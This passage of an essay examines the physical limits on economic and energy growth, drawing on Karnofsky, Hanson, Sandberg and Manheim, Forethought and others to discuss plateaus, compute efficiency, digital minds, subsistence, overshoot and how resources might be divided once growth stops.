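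Another reason to wait is fairness to people who cannot yet take part. Poorer countries cannot yet mine asteroids, and future generations cannot object to what people do now. According to Open Lunar's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025), countries at the 2025 UN talks widely endorsed fairness between generations in principle but still disagreed about how to apply it and how to share the benefits of mining. Waiting would preserve choices, because mining an asteroid cannot be undone.

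In 2019, the astronomer Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan proposed that people use no more than an eighth of the solar system's accessible material and leave the rest as wilderness. They chose an eighth because it is three doublings short of the whole, which gives a growing economy some time to slow down. Three doublings take about 60 years at the 3.5% yearly growth they considered, but would take only three years in an economy that doubled every year.

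### What restraint would cost

Restraint would do the most harm if it came early. Billions of people live on a small fraction of what a wealthy American has, and stopping physical growth at today's level would keep them poor unless richer people gave up much of what they own. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect faster research to bring medical advances that greatly extend healthy life, so delay could shorten lives as well as make them less comfortable. They cite evidence that richer societies spend more on safety, fight fewer wars and are more likely to become democratic. If that pattern holds, some growth would make later risks easier to manage.

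Abundance could also make countries more willing to cooperate. When everyone can become many times richer, a slightly larger share is worth less than avoiding a war over it. This argument is strongest while people still have unmet needs. A government that wants security or status cares about its share however large the total becomes, and a billionfold expansion would give it more to fight over.

A limit set after the first few doublings would harm people alive today much less than an earlier one. At ten or a hundred times present output, they could have most of what money can now buy, and further growth would mainly benefit people or digital beings who might otherwise never exist. Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give beings whose existence depends on the decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that governments would give them too little weight, because regulation can most easily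 restrict abundance when those who would benefit have not yet been born.

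## What a plateau would mean for the long run

An economy that doubled every year would go from today's energy use to the Sun's whole output in 44 years. At 2% growth a year, it would take about 1,500 years. The Sun will shine for roughly another five billion years, so at either rate, growth would take up only a tiny part of the time people could spend using what they had built.

Holden Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* gives the best-known version of the argument that today's growth must be temporary. It adapts a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it would become 3 × 10^70 times as large. At a high estimate of its mass, 4.5 trillion Suns, the Milky Way would contain about 5 × 10^69 atoms if it were all hydrogen. Each atom would therefore have to support more than five economies the size of today's.

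The calculation is generous, since nobody could reach most of the galaxy's atoms in 8,200 years even at the speed of light. But the number of atoms makes little difference, because with only the solar system's 10^57 atoms the limit falls from 8,200 years to about 6,600. Karnofsky adds that yearly doublings could last at most about 250 years and monthly doublings about 20 years. These limits are far too high, because they too assume that the economy could use the whole galaxy.

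He concludes that growth must stagnate, explode and then stop, or end in collapse. If 2% growth cannot last another 82 centuries, this century will probably be among the 80 or so fastest-growing in all of history. Some readers objected that a limit thousands of years away doesn't matter now. He replies in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that he tries to view history as an observer billions of years old would, and to such an observer present growth has only just begun. His argument is strong against steady growth over ten thousand years, but we can infer very little from it about the next hundred.

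### Whether value needs matter

GDP measures what people will pay for things, so better songs, medicines or experiences might keep adding to it without using more atoms. Matter can certainly be arranged in many ways. Even a Go board, with only 361 points, has more legal positions than the visible universe has atoms.

Karnofsky (2021), in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, accepts that this could happen in theory but tries to show how strange it would be. He imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as the world's current annual output, and that every atom in the galaxy becomes a person who enjoys a year of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach that total in 9,150 years, and 1,200 years later it would have to be 20 billion times larger again. If people ever learned to create so much value from so little matter, he expects they would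 do it quickly and then stop near the limit, not improve by 2% a year for millennia.

Sandberg and Manheim (2021) quantify the same intuition in *What is the upper limit of value?* They calculate the yearly return on everything humanity could invest today if people converted the entire mass of the Milky Way into something valuable over the next 100,000 years. Growth of 2% a year would multiply the world economy by 10^860 in that time.

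| What fills the galaxy | Value after 100,000 years | Equivalent yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, at its 2007 price | $10^49 | 0.075% |
| Humans who each produce $1 million a year | $4 × 10^51 | 0.08% |
| Humans who each produce as much as today's world economy | $4 × 10^59 | 0.1% |
| Humans who each produce $10^100 a year | $4 × 10^145 | 0.3% |

(Their estimate of what humanity could invest, $50 quadrillion, is ten times what their own 2% discount rate implies, but the correction barely changes the returns.)

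They also argue that value of every kind is finite. People reveal what they value by choosing between possible states of the world. A limited region with limited energy can hold only a limited amount of information, so it has a finite number of distinguishable states, and the best of them is a finite number of steps better than the worst.

Sandberg and Manheim argue that finite numbers can express the view that a human life is worth more than any number of bananas, which might seem to require infinite value. If the universe has room for at most M of any good, the least important good can be worth 1 and the next M + 1, so that no possible quantity of the first outweighs one unit of the second. They give a third good a value of M² + 1, which is too small. When M is 2, two units of the second good would be worth 6 and one unit of the third only 5. Using (M + 1)² instead fixes the error, and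 their conclusion still holds.

The proof, however, gives no useful date for when growth must end. By the proof's loosest estimate, the largest number anyone could store in the galaxy has about 3 × 10^133 digits, and value growing by 2% a year would take about 10^135 years to reach it. The case against long-run growth at today's rate therefore depends on the first argument, that the value of a kilogram of matter cannot rise by hundreds of orders of magnitude. That is very plausible, but nobody has proved it.

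The reasoning also assumes that present physics is roughly right. Sandberg and Manheim accept that it might not be, but note that relativity and quantum mechanics mostly added limits to older theories. Even if the universe is infinite, most of it is beyond anyone's influence. Tarsney and Wilkinson argue in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that, under many ways of valuing an infinite universe, people can reason as if only the part they can affect existed.

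### Beyond the Sun's output

Energy use might level off first at the limit that heat sets on Earth, rise again once industry moved into space, and level off a second time when collectors captured all the Sun's light. Industry might avoid the first plateau by moving into space early enough, but it could hardly avoid the second, because the nearest Sun-like stars, the pair in Alpha Centauri, are 4.4 light-years away. Together they give out about twice as much light as the Sun. Ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 44 years to reach them. If energy use doubled every year, it would grow from today's level to the Sun's entire output in about the same time.

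The table assumes yearly doublings within the solar system, expansion at the speed of light beyond it, and stars as bright as the Sun.

| Energy that industry uses | Compared with today | Doublings from today | Least time since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plausible limit on Earth | 500 times | 9 | 9 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 2 × 10^13 times | 44 | 35 years |
| All stars within 100 light-years | 3 × 10^17 times | 58 | 100 years |
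| The whole galaxy | 2 × 10^24 times | 81 | 60,000 years |

In the third stage a doubling takes about seven years on average, and in the fourth about 2,700. The slowdown follows from geometry. After t years of expansion at the speed of light, c, people could have reached every star within a distance ct. If each unit of space contains the same amount of starlight, ℓ, the available power is

Y = (4π/3) ℓ (ct)³

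Power therefore grows with the cube of time. Dividing its yearly increase by its total gives the percentage rate:

(dY/dt)/Y = 3/t

Growth is 3/t a year, where t is the number of years since the expansion began. That is 3% after a century, 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.03% after ten thousand. Each doubling takes about a quarter of the time that has already passed. At a tenth of the speed of light, the civilisation would always have a thousandth as many stars as it would at light speed, but it would grow at the same rate.

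The same geometry shows where exponential growth has to stop. To grow at a rate g, a civilisation must expand its radius at a rate of g/3, and *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* points out that the edge would have to move at the speed of light once the radius reached 3c/g. That is 150 light-years at 2% growth and 20 at 15%. For an economy that doubles every year it is 4.3 light-years, just short of Alpha Centauri, so yearly doublings could not continue past the solar system.

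Growth would be slower than the formula predicts because the Milky Way is a disc roughly a thousand light-years thick. After a few centuries the expansion would mostly be sideways, and growth would fall to about 2/t. It would nearly stop at the edge of the galaxy. Sandberg and Manheim note that only small galaxies lie within a million light-years or so, and that the next large one, Andromeda, is about two million away. The total resources within reach are finite because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, so nothing now more than about 14.5 billion light-years away can ever be reached.

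A plateau would affect how much weight people should give to the distant future. Economists often discount later benefits because money invested today would grow in the meantime. At 2% a year, an investment made a century into the expansion would be worth about 10^85 times as much by year 10,000. If it grew only as fast as the volume of space reached, which would increase with the cube of time, it would be worth a million times as much. Sandberg and Manheim conclude that this reason for discounting fails over very long periods, though the risk that the future never arrives is still a separate reason to discount.

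### More output from the same energy

Output can keep rising after energy use stops growing if people find better ways to use each joule. Forethought estimates that computing could still become much more energy-efficient.

The estimate for chips starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At room temperature, a joule is enough for about 3 × 10^20 erasures. If one arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, a joule could power 3 × 10^19 operations, compared with roughly 10^13 on today's chips. Energy efficiency could therefore improve by about six orders of magnitude, two of which could come from present chip designs. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might allow further gains.

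For software, Forethought estimates a gain of about 12 orders of magnitude, with a range of 9 to 15. Writing in March 2025, before GPT-6 existed, Forethought assumed that training it would take about 10^29 operations. A human brain performs about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning, so matching the brain's efficiency would save five orders of magnitude. Better teaching material and better algorithms than the brain's might add another 4 to 10.

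Together these central estimates come to 18 orders of magnitude, or 60 doublings, compared with the 44 doublings between today's energy use and the Sun's whole output. At 2% growth a year, they would last about 2,100 years. But the total ranges from 11 to 21 orders of magnitude, and the software figure rests on guesses about a model that nobody had built and about how far the brain falls short of the best possible learner. The chip figure is firmer because Landauer's limit is well-tested physics.

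The gains are also measured in what Forethought calls effective compute, the amount of computing that would give the same result with today's chips and software. If an AI could learn as much from a trillionth of the computing, the economy would not produce a trillion times as much, because it would still need materials and the extra thinking would become less useful as the easier problems ran out. Much of the gain might also come early, since AI could improve its own software faster than robots could build power stations. Little of it would then be left to raise output once energy use levelled off.

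Even on a very optimistic estimate, steady growth would eventually end. Forethought adds its limits for software, chips and chip production using all the Sun's energy, and gets a total of 32 orders of magnitude. Growth of 2% a year would use that up in about 3,700 years.

### Abundance or subsistence

A reader responding to Econlib's (2009) discussion of Hanson's calculation wrote that people who had reached the limit could "be content in the achievement". If energy use levelled off at a hundred times today's and the population stayed at 8 billion, each person would have 250 kilowatts, 2,500 times the power a human body uses. Sunlight could sustain that for as long as the Earth remained habitable.

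The shortage of atoms would also stop population growth, but people's incomes might fall a long way first. Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, argues that within the next million years economic growth must fall below the rate at which population could feasibly grow. After a million years, the cubic formula allows growth of only 0.0003% a year. If the population grew any faster, average income would fall, and it could keep falling until people had just enough to live on.

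Hanson put today's average income at about twenty times subsistence. The table shows how long population growth would take to reduce average income to subsistence from that level, and from much higher ones, if total output stayed fixed.

| Average income when growth stops | Population grows 1% a year | Population doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times subsistence, as today | 300 years | 4 years |
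| 20,000 times | 990 years | 14 years |
| 20 billion times | 2,370 years | 34 years |

A millionfold increase in wealth, from the second row to the third, delays subsistence by less than 1,400 years at ordinary human birth rates. Digital minds, unlike humans, could easily double in number every year if there were computers to run them. If each mind needed only 100 watts to survive, the same hundredfold energy supply would support 20 trillion of them.

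Malthus made a similar prediction about human beings, and *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025* (2025), a history blog post, explains why he was wrong. He wrote near the start of an unusual burst of population growth and assumed that such growth was normal for farming societies in every age. People in rich countries have since chosen to have fewer children, although they could afford more, which is good evidence that wealth does not automatically lead to crowding.

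A plateau is weaker evidence about what happens over thousands of years, because a small group that behaves differently can become the majority. If 1% of people belonged to families that grew by 1% a year and everyone else's numbers stayed level, the growing families would outnumber the rest after about 460 years. The evidence is much weaker for software, because one owner who wanted more copies could make them in an afternoon.

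*Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a reply to Hanson from the same period, collects ways people might escape subsistence and warns against calling any distant outcome inevitable just because one can't think of an alternative. Two of these ways seem fairly realistic. Governments could limit copying, though the limit would have to hold everywhere for a very long time. Or property rights could protect existing owners, who would stay rich if they didn't divide their resources among many heirs, even as average income fell to subsistence. Hanson's argument is sound if anyone may create new minds and those minds must compete for a fixed supply of resources. A society that kept control over either the creation of minds or access to resources could remain rich.

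### Overshoot

Growth could also carry an economy past the level it can sustain. How far it overshoots depends on how fast it is growing and how long people take to react. If they take two years to notice a limit and stop building, an economy growing at 2% a year ends up 4% too large, which is fairly easy to correct. One that doubles every year ends up at four times the sustainable size and has to shut down three-quarters of its industry.

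Balbi and Lingam describe three paths for a technological species whose energy use grows exponentially:

- It keeps growing on its home planet and dies out from the heat, typically within about 1,000 years at growth of around 1% a year.
- It slows to little or no growth, or shrinks for a time.
- It moves much of its industry into space, where it can spread its waste heat over a larger area.

The paths can overlap. A collapse that stopped short of extinction would cut energy use and put the species on the second path, and a species that expanded into space might still have to slow down later. According to Balbi and Lingam, heat could make a planet uninhabitable within a thousand years, but chemical rockets would need about 100,000 years to reach a neighbouring star, and most estimates for settling the galaxy run from 10 million to a billion years. On those figures, a species could not reach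 other stars in time to escape its home planet's limits, so it would have to use its own solar system or slow down.

If most intelligent species took the first path, it would help explain why astronomers have found no sign of them. But the lack of signs fits equally well with intelligent life being rare, or with species that are hard to detect because they use little energy. Balbi and Lingam give no probabilities for the three paths, and the first path requires a species to keep adding heat while its planet becomes unlivable.

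A partial collapse need not be permanent. If enough people, knowledge and working factories survived, an economy that lost 99% of its machines would recover in fewer than seven doublings, or about seven years at one doubling a year. Karnofsky uses "collapse" for something worse, a catastrophe after which growth never again reaches today's rate. The causes he takes most seriously are climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and advanced AI, all of which could happen before an economy reaches its physical limits.

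### Who would hold what

In a growing economy, a poor country can become rich without taking anything from its neighbours. At the plateau, once every collector site has an owner and output per site has stopped rising, it can become rich only at the expense of others.

Technology would have the opposite effect. Once the leader ran out of things to discover, a country twenty years behind would catch up in twenty years. Output per square kilometre of solar collector would then be similar everywhere, and each country's share of output would depend on the resources it held. On Earth this would favour countries with a lot of land. Australia has about 0.3% of the world's people but 5% of its land, much of it sunny desert. In space it would favour whoever had secured the best orbits and asteroids.

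Countries' shares of output could keep changing if owners were willing to sell their collectors. Suppose one country holds a tenth of the solar system's output and the others consume all their income. If collectors cost twenty times what they earn in a year and the first country spends half its income on buying more, its share grows by 2.5% a year and reaches half after 64 years. A patient country could therefore change a frozen distribution, although a government that saw its collectors as the basis of its power would probably refuse to sell them.

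In Forethought's note on whether one country could outgrow the others, Davidson considers how far power might concentrate before growth ended. If growth keeps accelerating, 51 of 100 equal owners could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Owners who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc, but Davidson thinks a shared ideology or a single government could keep a bloc from splitting. Either way, the process would stop at the plateau because nobody could outgrow anybody else. The remaining owners might then keep their positions as long as they could defend them.

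This makes decisions made during the fast period unusually important, though not necessarily final. Sandberg and Manheim point out that the end of fast growth does not by itself make anything irreversible, since a civilisation could still think for a long time and change course. Sending ships to other stars is closer to irreversible, because if everyone travels near the speed of light, a group that leaves ten years late can never overtake the first.

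### Slowing down without an explosion

Growth may fade long before it meets any of these limits. Vinding, in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, agrees that growth must fall almost to zero fairly soon in cosmic terms, but doubts that it will speed up first. World output grew by about 6% a year in the mid-1960s. By 2022, when he last updated his figures, output had doubled three times and growth had slowed to about 3% a year. He knows of no earlier time when growth was slower after three doublings, and thinks the fastest growth in history may already be over.

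He adds that most economists forecast further decline, that new ideas have become harder to find, and that many machines are already close to their maximum efficiency. He also doubts that machines designing better machines would be new. Intel has long used computers containing its own chips to design the next ones, and its growth slowed as it became larger.

Part of this evidence is out of date. Vinding wrote that the computing used in the largest AI training runs seemed to have stopped growing exponentially after 2018, but sales of AI computing power have lately been doubling every nine months. The Intel example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company still needed engineers, builders and suppliers, and could not double their numbers at will. Slower world growth has a similar explanation, since population growth peaked in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half.

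His figures are better evidence about what happens if full automation never arrives. If growth started at 3% a year and halved every fifty years, roughly as it has since the 1960s, output would level off at about nine times its present size. If energy use rose in proportion, it would go through a little over three of the thirteen doublings that the Earth's sunlight allows.
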